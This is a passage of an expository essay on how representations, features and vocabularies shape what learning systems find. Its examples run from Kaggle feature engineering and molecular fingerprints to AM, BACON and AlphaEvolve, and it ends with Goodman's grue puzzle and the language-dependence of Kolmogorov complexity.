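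The features made more difference than the models here, but they came from people who had beaten more than a thousand rivals on that particular dataset, while the models were general-purpose. This is the right comparison for an entrant deciding how to spend the next month, but it is weaker evidence of how much features and algorithms matter when people put equal effort into both.

In six of the ten competitions, the winning expert features also drew on the test cases, which Kaggle usually gives entrants without the answers. In a competition run by the bank Santander, XGBoost scored 0.51 on standard features and 0.52 with expert features computed from the training data alone. It scored 0.99 when the features also recorded which values appeared in the test data. The researchers rightly report these results separately, because a learner cannot derive such features from the columns it already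 has.

Leaderboard positions magnify small differences in score. With the full set of expert features, the tuned XGBoost rose from 0.66 to 0.99 on the Porto Seguro leaderboard, but its score on the competition's own measure of accuracy rose only from 0.2878 to 0.2912, or about 1 per cent, because thousands of entrants had scored within that range. Leaderboards also magnify differences between models. In a contest about insurance quotes, LightGBM scored 0.9648 and XGBoost 0.9678, which put them at 0.41 and 0.91 on the leaderboard. Tschalzev and colleagues repeated the analysis with the competitions' original measures and report that their main findings held.

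The study had already trained more than 200,000 models, so it did not repeat the runs to get error bars. Small differences on a single dataset could therefore be due to chance. The average gain from expert features is unlikely to be due to chance, because it appears in all seven models. Most of the data came from finance in North America and Europe, so it is unclear whether the pattern extends to other fields.

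### Fingerprints and learned representations of molecules

Chemistry is a useful second case because someone has to turn each molecule into a row of numbers. A common method, the *ECFP fingerprint*, lists the neighbourhood around each atom out to a fixed distance, converts each neighbourhood into a number, and marks that number's place in a list of fixed length. Another option is to calculate *descriptors*, properties such as charge and surface area that chemists have long used to describe compounds. More recently, researchers have trained neural networks on large chemical databases and used the networks' internal numbers, called *embeddings*, as the features. Deep networks learn their own features very successfully from images, so researchers had reason to hope they would do the same for molecules.

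Praski, Adamczyk and Czech (2025), in *Benchmarking Pretrained Molecular Embedding Models for Molecular Representation Learning*, compared 24 pretrained networks with four fingerprints on 25 classification tasks, such as predicting whether a compound is toxic. They left the networks unchanged and trained the same simple classifiers on each representation. They measured the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 50 per cent for guessing. The network CheMeleon averaged 81.2 per cent, the ECFP fingerprint 80.0 and the weakest network 72.1. By their statistical test, only CheMeleon did better than ECFP, while nine other representations were practically equivalent to it and 17 were worse.

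On 11 further datasets, CheMeleon again came out slightly ahead, 82.1 to 81.0, but the test was inconclusive about whether the advantage was big enough to matter. ECFP processes 10,000 molecules in less than a second, while CheMeleon takes ten seconds and some competing methods take four minutes.

The four networks that ranked above ECFP had all learned, at least in part, by predicting descriptors that standard chemistry software calculates. Networks that learned by filling in hidden parts of molecules, or by matching different views of the same molecule, mostly did worse. So the best learned representations drew considerably on hand-made ones. Many users would adapt the networks to each task, but Praski and colleagues did not, so their result may understate how well networks perform when they have plenty of task data to adapt to.

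Their experiment compares representations with each other, so it cannot show how much the learner matters. Talkhan, Abdelbaky and Omara (2026) point out in *Representation and Model Contributions on Small Molecular Benchmarks* that researchers often compare a new model that uses one representation with a random forest that uses a fingerprint, then credit the whole improvement to the model. Talkhan and colleagues instead ran old and new learners on old and new representations, and calculated how much each change affected the results.

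One of their learners was TabPFN, a *tabular foundation model*. This is a neural network that has trained in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. It reads the labelled rows of a new table and predicts the missing answers without any further training. These are the errors in predicting how well a compound dissolves in water, on a scale where one unit is a factor of ten:

| Learner | ECFP fingerprint | Descriptors |
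|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 1.450 | 0.766 |
| TabPFN | 1.373 | 0.733 |

Moving from the fingerprint to descriptors cuts the error by 0.684 for the random forest and by 0.640 for TabPFN, an average of 0.662. Moving from the random forest to TabPFN cuts it by 0.077 on the fingerprint and by 0.033 on descriptors, an average of 0.055. Changing the representation therefore reduced the error about twelve times as much as changing the learner. DGT, a recent neural network that reads the molecule's atoms and bonds directly, had a published error of 0.925, which is well below the fingerprint baseline of 1.450 but higher than the error of the random forest with descriptors.

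The representation still mattered more than the algorithm when Talkhan and colleagues removed three descriptors, including an estimate of how readily a compound dissolves in fat. That estimate is closely related to the property being predicted, so it could have accounted for the result. The representation also mattered more on nearly 7,000 molecules from another source, and for predicting fat-solubility itself.

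The result did not hold for every task. For predicting the energy released when a molecule enters water, the representation mattered more than the algorithm when the starting fingerprint was ECFP. When it was an older fingerprint, a list of 166 structures picked by experts, neither effect was significantly larger. On four classification datasets, only one of 20 comparisons showed a significant difference between the two effects. For predicting whether a compound binds to a particular enzyme, the random forest did better with ECFP than with descriptors. This fits what Praski and colleagues found in their study of classification tasks, that ECFP is hard to beat. Descriptors suit physical properties, as one might expect, since chemists devised them to describe those properties.

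The choice of learner had a smaller effect. With descriptors, another foundation model, Google's TabFM, beat the random forest on all seven datasets. The ranking of learners could also change with the representation. On fat-solubility, the random forest beat TabPFN when both used ECFP (0.851 to 0.903, where lower is better) but lost when both used descriptors (0.747 to 0.646). Anyone who tested the two learners on only one of these representations would have reached a conclusion that depended on which one they picked.

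### Generating features automatically

Designing features by hand takes experts a lot of work, so programmers have long tried to automate it. Older tools such as autofeat and OpenFE compute a very large number of column combinations and keep those that seem to help, which is slow. *TabPrep*, by Tschalzev and colleagues, tested both tools on 51 datasets, and autofeat ran out of time or memory on 33 and OpenFE on 22. On the rest, autofeat typically multiplied training time by 180 and OpenFE by 19.

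TabPrep generates features of a few kinds that learners tend to miss, up to a fixed number. It applies arithmetic to pairs of columns, beginning with division because that is the hardest operation for a learner to approximate. It also encodes combinations of categories by their average outcome, and expresses numbers relative to their group, such as a salary compared with the average for the same job. It typically took six times the training time.

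Tschalzev and colleagues added TabPrep to a linear model, LightGBM, a neural network called TabM, and TabPFN-2.5, and all four improved on average. On 24 of the 51 datasets, one of the four then beat the best previous result from 25 tuned models. Two newer foundation models, TabPFN-2.6 and TabICLv2, came out during the work, and including them in the comparison reduces the 24 to 19. TabPFN-2.5 with TabPrep still beat both of them overall, so in this comparison better features helped more than a newer model did.

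### Does the newest generation still need them?

Foundation models for tables have quickly become able to handle larger datasets. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) lists the first TabPFN, from 2023, as built for 1,000 rows and 100 columns, and TabPFN-3, from 2026, as built for a million rows and 200 columns. A network trained on enough artificial tables may have learned to find ratios between columns by itself.

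*Do Tabular Foundation Models Still Need Feature Engineering?* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applied 26 transformations to 13 small datasets, using successive versions of TabPFN and a rival family, TabICL, and recorded the gain from the best transformation for each dataset. On classification, the median gain in F1, a score that combines missed cases and false alarms, fell from 1.21 percentage points with the first TabPFN to 0.25 with TabPFN-3. On predicting numbers, the reduction in error fell from 2.06 per cent with TabPFN-2 to 0.19 per cent with TabPFN-3. Even these figures overstate the benefit of feature engineering, because the researchers picked the best transformation after seeing the test results. The typical transformation had no effect or made results worse.

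One of the datasets records the noise that aircraft wing sections make in a wind tunnel. TabPrep cut the error of TabPFN-2.5 from 1.134 to 1.030. The newer TabPFN-3 had an error of 1.008 without TabPrep, which raised it slightly, to 1.022. TabPFN-3 seems to capture on its own most of what the features added to TabPFN-2.5.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Wu and colleagues used datasets of about 1,500 rows or fewer, whereas TabPrep's gains were especially large between 10,000 and 100,000 rows. Wu and colleagues also applied TabPrep every time, while its designers recommend tuning whether to use it. The downward trend is based on few datasets, and it was statistically significant under one standard correction for multiple tests but narrowly missed significance under a stricter one. Nobody has yet run the equivalent test of TabPFN-3 on the larger tables where engineered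 features helped most, so it is too early to say that the latest models have made feature engineering obsolete.

Strong models can rearrange the columns they are given, but someone still has to choose those columns, and a bad representation does great damage. When Wu and colleagues replaced each measurement in the wing data with one of a few equal-width ranges, the error of TabPFN-3 rose from 1.008 to 3.526. The ranges discard detail that no learner can recover. In the solubility results from Talkhan and colleagues, the error of TabPFN-3 nearly doubled when it got a fingerprint instead of descriptors.

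Language models might help with that decision, because they can read the column headings. A model that knows something about lending could suggest dividing repayments by income without trying thousands of other combinations. However, in *TabPrep*, Tschalzev and colleagues note that language models do not always suggest useful features, and that fair tests are difficult because the models may already have seen the benchmark data. For example, the winning Kaggle entries that the earlier study rebuilt are public, so a language model that proposes the right feature for the Porto Seguro data may be remembering it, which would not help a bank with a private table.

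## Choosing the vocabulary for rules and ontologies

Many programs state what they learn as explicit rules that combine a table's columns, such as "refuse the loan if repayments exceed half of income". The program's designer chooses its *primitives*, the concepts that the rule language uses without defining them. Two vocabularies can express exactly the same rules and still lead a learner to different conclusions, because most rule learners prefer short rules and a rule that is short in one vocabulary may be long in the other.

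### Two lamps and a bell

Suppose a panel has two lamps, A and B, and a bell that rings when exactly one of them is on. A learner whose vocabulary has "and", "or" and "not" can state this rule as "(A and not B) or (not A and B)", which takes nine symbols, not counting brackets. If the vocabulary also has "xor" (exclusive or), the rule is "A xor B", which takes three.

A rival rule is that the bell rings when at least one lamp is on. This is "A or B", which has three symbols in either vocabulary. A common way to favour short rules is to halve a rule's starting probability for each symbol it contains. Without xor, "exactly one" is six symbols longer than "at least one", so "at least one" starts out 64 times as probable. With xor, both rules have three symbols and start out equally probable.

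(The factor depends on the grammar too. If the language allows any nesting, "(A or B) and not (A and B)" takes only eight symbols and the factor drops to 32. Nine is the minimum for learners that must write every rule as a list of alternatives.)

The evidence needed to overcome a factor of 64 depends on which cases the learner sees and how accurate the records are. The two rules disagree only when both lamps are on. If the records are always right, one such case rules out the wrong rule. If one record in ten is wrong, a silent bell with both lamps on is nine times as likely under "exactly one" as under the other rule. After one such case the odds still favour the wrong rule by 64 to 9, but after two they favour the right one by 81 to 64.

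Suppose the learner sees only panels on which the bell rang, picked at random from those the true rule allows. "At least one" allows three kinds of panel and "exactly one" allows two, so each example with a single lamp on is 1.5 times as likely under "exactly one". It takes eleven such examples to outweigh the factor of 64. If the learner instead sees both ringing and silent panels, but never one with both lamps on, the factor of 64 never changes, and the learner will confidently predict a bell the first time both lamps light up.

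The gap grows quickly with more lamps. With four lamps, the rule "an odd number of lamps is on" takes seven symbols with xor and 79 as a list of cases, a difference of 72 bits.

### Which vocabulary people use

In *The Logical Primitives of Thought*, Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2016) use the same pair of rules, with red things and squares instead of lamps, and argue that neither rule is simpler independently of the vocabulary used to state it. They connect this to the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about the invented colour word "grue". They also saw that it could be useful in experiments, because if people prefer rules that are short in their own mental vocabulary, the rules they find easy are a clue to what that vocabulary contains.

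In an online experiment, 1,596 people had to work out the meaning of "wudsy", a word in an alien language. Each person saw 25 sets of one to five shapes of various colours and sizes. For each set, they said which shapes were wudsy and then saw the right answers, which stayed on the screen. There were 108 possible meanings, from "circle" to "the same shape as exactly one other blue object". People were right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for guessing.

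The three researchers then built a model learner that starts with a preference for short rules, updates on each example, and gradually forgets. They gave it different sets of primitives, fitted each version to people's responses to one sequence of examples, and tested it on the responses to another. Selected results for the meanings that need only logical connectives are below. *Log-likelihood* measures how probable the model made people's answers, and a figure nearer zero is better.

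| What the model learner had | Log-likelihood | Variation in responses explained |
|---|---|---|
| And, or, not, "implies", "if and only if" | −16,297 | 88% |
| And, or, not | −16,427 | 87% |
| Only "not both" | −16,816 | 84% |
| Only "neither" | −16,860 | 85% |
| The first vocabulary, with no preference for short rules | −19,122 | 77% |
| No rules, only similarity to earlier examples | −23,634 | 55% |

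Changing from the best set of connectives to the worst worsened the result by 563 units. Keeping the best set but removing the preference for short rules worsened it by 2,825. In this comparison, the way the learner ranks rules mattered about five times as much as the vocabulary. However, a rule's length depends on the vocabulary it is written in, so removing the preference for short rules also removes most of the vocabulary's influence.

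The evidence for any particular vocabulary is weaker than the table's ranking suggests. Piantadosi and colleagues' statistical test did not distinguish the fullest set from four others, including plain "and, or, not". The ranking also depends on the measure used. Plain "and, or, not" explained 70 per cent of the variation in the meanings' average difficulty, compared with 61 per cent for "not both" and 60 per cent for the fullest set.

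Vocabularies with and without "if and only if" differed most clearly on exclusive-or meanings. With that primitive, "exactly one" can be written in four symbols, as "not (A if and only if B)". People still found "circle xor blue" harder than "circle or blue". They seem to have something close to exclusive-or available but to use it less readily than "or", and a list of the primitives in a vocabulary can't capture that difference.

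Some vocabularies could not express all 108 meanings in the full set. A learner limited to logical connectives cannot express "there is another object of the same colour", which people learned fairly quickly. Adding "there is", "for all" and "there is at most one" raised the share of variation explained from 58 to 66 per cent. Adding the power to generalise over properties, as in "there is some colour that every object has", made the fit worse whichever other primitives were included.

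This can change what a learner concludes. In one run of the model, the true meaning was "exactly one other object has the same colour", which takes a long expression in a language whose only quantifiers are "there is" and "for all". After all 25 sets, the model learner had settled on "at least one other object has the same colour". Some of the other vocabularies have "there is exactly one" as a single primitive.

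Piantadosi and colleagues chose the 108 meanings by hand and fixed the basic features (shape, colour and size) in advance, so they tested only part of what goes into a vocabulary. They also limit their claim to which ideas come naturally when someone is guessing a rule from examples, since people can plainly think about "not both".

### Changing the vocabulary during learning

A designer who picks the wrong primitives would like the learner to repair the mistake. Two of Utgoff's terms help explain what this repair involves. He calls a bias strong if it allows few rules, and correct if the rules it allows include the true one.

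With two lamps there are 16 possible rules. A language with only "and" and "or" can express four of them: A, B, both, and at least one. A language with only "xor" can also express four: A, B, exactly one, and never. The two biases are equally strong, but only the second is correct for this bell. Adding "not" to the first language makes all 16 rules expressible. The resulting bias is correct, but it is so weak that the learner cannot predict anything about panels it has not seen unless it prefers some rules to others.

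A strong bias can be attractive for reasons unrelated to its correctness. Turney describes factory engineers who lost confidence in decision trees because each new batch of data from the same process produced a very different tree, even when the trees predicted well. He suggests a stronger bias as one way to make results more repeatable. A learner choosing among four rules will give the same answer more often than one choosing among sixteen, whether or not the true rule is among the four.

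Data can show that a bias is incorrect, but only if they are clean. Suppose the learner with "and" and "or" sees the bell ring with lamp A alone and with lamp B alone. Only the rule "A or B" fits both cases. If the bell is then silent with both lamps on, no rule fits. Either a record is wrong or the language lacks a word it needs, and the learner cannot tell which from the data alone.

When a learning program's language could not express the rule to be learned, Utgoff's program STABB, described in *Shift of Bias for Inductive Concept Learning* (1986), extended the language. STABB worked alongside LEX, a program that learned which steps to take when solving integrals. One useful step for integrating a power of cosine, such as cos⁷x, is to split off one cosine and rewrite the remaining cos⁶x as (1 − sin²x)³. The step works for the powers 3, 5 and 7 but not for 6, and a language with no term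 for odd numbers cannot express this condition concisely.

Utgoff divided the repair into three parts: proposing a new concept, translating it into the terms of the language, and fitting it in among the existing concepts so that other rules can use it. STABB could propose a concept in two ways. The cruder way was to define a new term as the smallest combination of existing terms that covered the examples, such as "3 or 7". The other was to work backwards from a successful solution to find what had made it succeed. For example, splitting one cosine off a kth power leaves the power k − 1, which must be divisible by 2, so k must be odd. The second method produces a far better concept, but it requires knowledge of integration that the examples alone would not have supplied.

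Haase (1987) argues in *Discovery Systems* that a program can keep making discoveries only if it can build new concepts from the ones it has already discovered. A program that only combines the concepts it was given will eventually run out of possible definitions. If it can also reuse the concepts it discovers, the number of reachable concepts grows exponentially with each round, so it needs a good way to choose which ones to pursue.

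### AM and the fit between Lisp and mathematics

Haase's argument came from studying AM, a program that Douglas Lenat finished in 1976. Lenat designed it to discover mathematics by starting with simple ideas about sets and lists and modifying them. AM represented each concept as a short program in Lisp, a programming language built around lists. It used a large collection of rules of thumb to guide which concepts it worked on and how it changed them.

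AM's route to numbers began with a small change to a definition. Lenat had defined two lists as equal if both are empty, or if their first items match and the rest of each list is equal. Deleting the condition about first items turns this into a test of whether two lists have the same length. AM then looked for a standard form that would make any two lists of the same length identical, and found one by replacing every item with the symbol T. A list of three T's can stand for three. From there AM reached addition and multiplication. It found that some numbers have only factorisations into pairs, and grouped these into a class, the primes. Restricting addition to primes led it to propose Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than two is the sum of two primes.

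AM's basic actions were edits to Lisp code. Lenat later wrote that these edits produced so many useful concepts only because of a "deep relationship between LISP and Mathematics" (*EURISKO*, 1983), whereas many people had credited AM's rules of thumb. Lenat and Brown developed Lenat's explanation into a general account of representation in discovery in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984).

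The fit between vocabulary and domain matters partly because it affects how many definitions a program must try. If a program can make 50 single edits to a definition, a concept one edit away takes at most 50 tries, while one three edits away may take 125,000. A simple search can therefore look very capable when the language puts the interesting concepts close together.

Lenat found some evidence for this when he tried to have the same kinds of edits discover new rules of thumb, which AM had represented as large lumps of Lisp. The results were almost always useless and often worse than useless. He then designed a language that split each rule of thumb into dozens of labelled slots for its conditions, actions and so on, and reported that the edits usually produced meaningful variations again. The resulting program, EURISKO, designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and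 again in 1982, after the organisers had changed the rules.

This before-and-after comparison favours representation, but it was not a controlled experiment. Lenat developed the new language over several years, "partly by design and partly by evolution", and other parts of the system changed at the same time. The tournaments did not test the language by itself either, because Lenat had entered 146 concepts about the game by hand.

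Others doubted that anyone could explain AM's success from what Lenat had published. Ritchie and Hanna (1984) used the program as an example of research built on impressive systems whose theoretical content nobody has clearly stated, and called its techniques "somewhat obscure". If we don't know what the rules of thumb did, we can't work out how much of the credit belongs to Lisp. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, similarly argued in an online post that AM's behaviour was novel and interesting, but that nobody had done the follow-up studies needed to find its causes.

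Haase took the program apart and partly rebuilt it, and his findings complicate both explanations. The procedure that produced the lists of T's only ever ran once. It recognised only a few ways of grouping lists, which Lenat had fixed in advance, and its output was too simple for the procedure to process again. AM also did not identify the lists as numbers. Lenat gave them that name after looking at them, and the name supplied much of the meaning that observers credited to the program.

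### The columns that BACON received

A similar dispute surrounds BACON, a program that looked for laws in tables of numbers. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon, Gary Bradshaw and Jan Zytkow described it in *Scientific Discovery* (1987). Its central rules were to divide one column by another if the two rose together, multiply them if one rose while the other fell, and report a law if a column was constant.

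These rules are enough to recover Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's distance from the sun (D) to the time it takes to orbit it (P). In the table, distance is in multiples of the Earth's and time is in years.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.606 | 0.621 | 0.998 |
| Earth | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.862 | 0.439 | 2.282 | 1.001 |

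D and P rise together, so BACON divides them. D/P falls as D rises, so it multiplies the two and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies again and gets D³/P², which is constant to within about 0.2 per cent. In three steps, BACON reaches a law that Kepler found in 1618, after more than twenty years of interest in the problem.

David Chalmers, Robert French and Douglas Hofstadter objected in *High-Level Perception, Representation, and Analogy* (1992) that BACON was given only the two relevant quantities, so the hard part was already done. They argued that Kepler would not have needed years if he had been given a short list of distances and periods and told to find an equation connecting them. In their view, deciding how to see a situation is a central part of thinking, and a program that receives a finished representation skips it.

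An observer on Earth sees how long a planet takes to return to the same position relative to the sun, rather than its true period. This takes 0.317 years for Mercury, 2.135 for Mars and 1.092 for Jupiter. The figure rises and then falls as distance from the sun increases, so neither of BACON's first two rules applies. The true periods can be computed from these figures. Mars's, for example, is 1 ÷ (1 − 1/2.135), or 1.881 years. But the formula assumes that the Earth also goes round the sun, so a column of true periods already contains a good part of Copernicus's astronomy.

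One answer from BACON's defenders was an experiment. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), Yulin Qin and Herbert Simon gave 14 people the planetary figures without saying what they were. Four found Kepler's law, using methods much like BACON's. This supports the claim that BACON's search resembles what people do, but it also supports the critics, because students given prepared columns could do in a laboratory session what had taken Kepler decades.

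The defenders have a better argument from history. Kepler already had distances and periods, though less accurate ones, when he published his first attempt to relate them in 1596. He took another 22 years to find the right function, so the search was a real part of the discovery, even if it wasn't all of it.

Later versions of BACON could also introduce some new quantities. Given only the current produced by each combination of battery and wire, the program could assign each battery and wire a number that accounted for the currents, in effect inventing voltage and conductance. A person still had to specify that batteries and wires were the things to vary.

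In *Analogy Just Looks Like High Level Perception* (1998), Kenneth Forbus, Dedre Gentner and two colleagues made the same objection to Copycat, a program from Hofstadter's own group that forms its own descriptions of short strings of letters while it looks for analogies between them. They pointed out that Copycat chooses among concepts that its designers wrote by hand for that tiny domain. The programs still differ in degree, because Copycat can change its description of a problem halfway through, while the early BACON could not change what its columns measured.

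### What a vocabulary takes to exist

Some choices of vocabulary are about what kinds of things exist, as well as how to combine them. BACON's table is based on the assumptions that there are planets, that each has one average distance from the sun, and that the moon does not belong in the list. In *What Is a Knowledge Representation?* (1993), Randall Davis, Howard Shrobe and Peter Szolovits called such decisions *ontological commitments* and argued that anyone who selects a representation is also deciding "how and what to see in the world". An *ontology* is a list of the kinds of things, properties and relations that a formal system recognises.

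One of their examples is an electronic circuit. An engineer can describe it as components joined by wires that carry signals instantly, or in terms of electromagnetic fields, which take time to spread. The first description ignores the length of the wires, so an engineer using it cannot ask why a signal arrives late. That delay can matter, because even light travels only about 10 centimetres during one cycle of a 3-gigahertz chip. Another example is medical diagnosis. One expert system might contain rules linking symptoms to diseases, and another a set of typical cases to compare with the patient. The first encourages people to ask which symptoms are evidence for a disease, and the second encourages them to ask which typical case the patient most resembles.

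Davis, Shrobe and Szolovits did not regard this as a defect. Every representation of a thing, except the thing itself, leaves something out, and one that focuses on the right parts makes a complicated world manageable. They advised choosing the focus knowingly.

While building EURISKO, Lenat counted six possible meanings of "the size of ships is large". It may mean that every ship is large, that a ship is large unless someone says otherwise, or that there are many ships. In a program, it may even mean that the stored entry for ships takes up a lot of memory. Lenat therefore gave EURISKO separate entries for the set of all ships, the typical ship and the list of ships in a fleet, because a program that confuses them will draw wrong conclusions from a true sentence. A system with only one entry for "ships" could not record which meaning its user intended.

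### Representation in AI program search

The argument over AM has come up again with much more powerful systems. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a computer program, scores each new version automatically, and builds on the best ones. As with AM, what it can easily find depends on what its programs describe.

*AlphaEvolve* by Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), which introduced the system of the same name, lists several ways to set up the same mathematical problem. The system can modify the solution itself, written as a string, a program that constructs the solution from scratch, or a program that searches for one within a time limit. It can also develop solutions and search programs together. Novikov and colleagues found that different set-ups suited different problems. They suggested that programs which construct a solution work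 best when it is highly symmetrical, because symmetrical objects have short descriptions, and that irregular objects are easier to find with a custom search.

They offered that as a hypothesis, and their controlled tests concerned the algorithm. On two problems, they switched off parts of the system one at a time, including the process of building on earlier programs, and tried a weaker language model. Each change made the results worse, so the search procedure clearly matters when the set-up stays fixed.

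Changing the set-up improved the results of FunSearch, DeepMind's earlier system. In *Mathematical Discoveries from Program Search with Large Language Models*, Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) used it to look for large sets of points on a grid with no three in a line. When they read one of its programs, they noticed a symmetry they had not known about. They then restricted the search to constructions with that symmetry and found larger sets. People turned a clue in the system's output into a new representation, much as Lenat did when he recognised the numbers among AM's lists.

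The set-up also determines the kind of answer. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (2025), Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner ran AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In one mode, it evolved programs that search for the best object of a particular size, which can produce a record without an explanation. In another, it had to find a single program that works for every size, which can reveal a general pattern that a mathematician may be able to prove.

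*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), by Yonatan Gideoni, Sebastian Risi and Yarin Gal, gives the most direct comparison of the search with the set-up. They compared elaborate systems of this type with two much simpler ways of generating programs with a language model, and the simple ones did as well or better. On the mathematical problems, they concluded that the search space and the expert knowledge in the prompt mostly determined how good the results could get and how quickly, and that the search method was secondary. They saw designing a good search space as the main difficulty, and experts still did this by hand. As with the Kaggle competitions, though, the comparison sets specialists' work on one problem against general-purpose methods, and all of the methods relied on a capable language model.

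## Whether simplicity or similarity can pick the right vocabulary

The rule for the bell was short in a vocabulary with "xor" and long in one without it, so the conclusions of a learner that prefers short rules depend on the words someone chose for it. This would matter less if people could find the right words without relying on words they already have. Similarity might help, since good words seem to group things that are alike, and simplicity might help, since good words seem to make true theories short. Philosophers and mathematicians have tried both, and this section starts with a puzzle about emeralds.

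### Grue and bleen

Nelson Goodman presented the puzzle in lectures at the University of London in 1953 and published it in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. It uses an invented colour word, *grue*, and any future cut-off date, such as the start of 2030. A thing is grue if it is green and examined before then, or if it is blue and not examined before then.

Suppose every emerald that anyone has examined so far has been green. Then every one of them has also been grue, and two arguments have exactly the same form:

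- All the emeralds examined so far are green, so all emeralds are green.
- All the emeralds examined so far are grue, so all emeralds are grue.

Both fit the evidence perfectly, but they disagree about an emerald that a miner first digs up in 2031. If all emeralds are green, it will be green. If all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. (No stone has to change colour. A grue emerald that nobody sees until 2031 was blue all along.)

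Most people's first reaction is that "grue" is a trick, because its definition contains a date. Goodman replied with a second word, *bleen*, which applies to a thing if it is blue and examined before 2030, or green and not examined by then. A speaker who grew up with grue and bleen would need the date to define our colours. For this speaker, a thing is green if it is grue and examined before 2030, or bleen and not examined by then. It is blue if it is bleen and examined before 2030, or grue and not examined by then.

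Goodman used the term *projecting* for extending a word from examined cases to unexamined ones. He concluded that the form of an inference cannot determine which words we should project. Goodman (1984) later wrote that a valid induction needs both the right formal relations between sentences and the right categories, and that a system of categories is neither true nor false.

A ban on complicated definitions would not solve the problem. Titelbaum (2010), in *Not Enough There There*, points out that we project "bilaterally symmetrical", although its definition combines facts about the left and right sides. Words tied to dates can also support good predictions. "At home" applied to three different places during Titelbaum's years as a graduate student, yet anyone could have predicted that he would be at home at the end of each day.

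### Three answers from two emeralds

Goodman's puzzle can affect calculated probabilities. Titelbaum's *Symmetry and Evidential Support* (2011) shows this with the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1950 method for measuring how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Suppose there are two emeralds and we find that emerald 1 is green. How probable is it that emerald 2 is green?

Carnap's method gives each possible pattern equal probability, ignoring which emerald is which. Either both emeralds are green, exactly one is, or neither is, so each pattern gets 1/3. Exactly one can be green in two ways, so each way gets 1/6. The probability that emerald 1 is green is 1/2, the sum of 1/3 for both being green and 1/6 for only emerald 1 being green. If emerald 1 is green, the probability that emerald 2 is green too is 1/3 divided by 1/2, or 2/3. That seems sensible, since finding one green emerald should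 make us expect another.

We can also describe the same emeralds with H, a small-scale version of grue. Emerald 1 is H if it is green, and emerald 2 is H if it is not green. The method now gives 1/3 each to "both are H", "exactly one is H" and "neither is H".

| Case | Probability using "green" | Probability using "H" |
|---|---|---|
| Both emeralds are green | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Only emerald 1 is green | 1/6 | 1/3 |
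| Only emerald 2 is green | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Neither is green | 1/3 | 1/6 |

With H, the probability that emerald 2 is green falls to 1/3, so finding one green emerald makes us expect that the next will not be green. Titelbaum also tries a language that treats the pair as a single object, with the predicates "the first stone is green" and "the two stones match". Each of the four cases then gets 1/4, and the probability that emerald 2 is green stays at 1/2. All three languages can state the same facts about the emeralds, but under the same method, a green emerald counts as evidence that the next one is green, evidence that it isn't, or no evidence either way, depending on the language.

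### Counting shared properties

Counting shared properties cannot show that green things resemble one another more than grue things do, so it cannot justify preferring the word "green". It is the obvious way to measure similarity without favouring a vocabulary in advance, but in 1969 Satosi Watanabe proved that every pair of things shares the same number of properties. This result is now known as the *ugly duckling theorem*.

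In the proof, a property is the set of objects that have it, so there are 2ⁿ possible properties of n objects. Two objects share a property when its set contains both of them. Each of the other n − 2 objects can be in or out of that set, so any two objects share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

Take two swans, A and B, and a duckling, D. The eight possible properties belong to none of them, only A, only B, only D, only A and B, only A and D, only B and D, or all three. The two swans share two properties, the one that belongs only to A and B and the one that belongs to all three. Each swan also shares two with the duckling, the one that belongs only to that pair and the one that belongs to all three. Every pair shares 2³⁻² = 2 properties, so by this count the duckling is as much like a swan as the swans are like each other.

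"Being A or D" is hardly a property, and the two swans are clearly more alike if only whiteness and a long neck count. But then we have to decide which properties count before we can measure similarity. Psychologists have made the same point with the example that a zebra is more like a barber's pole than like a horse if stripes count for enough. The theorem depends on equal weighting, as the no-free-lunch theorem does, and no animal weighs all properties equally. An animal that did would have no reason to avoid a tiger after seeing another one kill. The theorem therefore shows that we cannot find out which properties matter by counting them, but not that all things really are equally alike.

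### The shortest program

Simplicity looks more promising, because mathematicians have a definition of it that does not depend on the subject matter. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of symbols is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has high complexity.

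The complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, so it depends on the programming language. A *universal* language is one that can express any program. According to the *invariance theorem*, for any two universal languages U and V, there is a constant c such that the complexity of every string in U is within c of its complexity in V. Muhlstein (2020) sketches the proof in *The Relativity of Induction*. Because U is universal, it can express an interpreter for V. Putting this interpreter in front of any V program makes it a U program, and the interpreter's length doesn't depend on the string.

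The constant becomes negligible for very long strings, but it can be arbitrarily large, depending on the pair of languages, and people only have finite data. Suppose that in an ordinary language U, the shortest program for the endless sequence "green, green, green" is 20 bits long, and the shortest for "green until 2030, then blue" is 40. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's starting probability, "always green" begins about a million times as probable as its rival.

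We can define another language, V, in which the one-bit program "0" prints the grue sequence and any program that begins with "1" runs the rest of itself in U. V is universal, and no string's shortest program is more than one bit longer in V than in U. The green sequence takes 21 bits in V, but the grue sequence takes only one, so "green until 2030, then blue" starts out about a million times as probable as "always green". Because both hypotheses predict the same observations until 2030, examining green emeralds before then doesn't change these odds.

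Muhlstein proves more generally that for any finite data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit them, some universal language makes the hypotheses as simple or as complex, relative to one another, as we like. Looking for the simplest language does not help, because every universal language is the simplest by its own standard. In 2010, Markus Müller looked for a stable set of probabilities over universal machines, based on how easily they can simulate one another, but Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, report that none exists. They also consider requiring short translations to and from some reference language, but then someone has to choose the reference.

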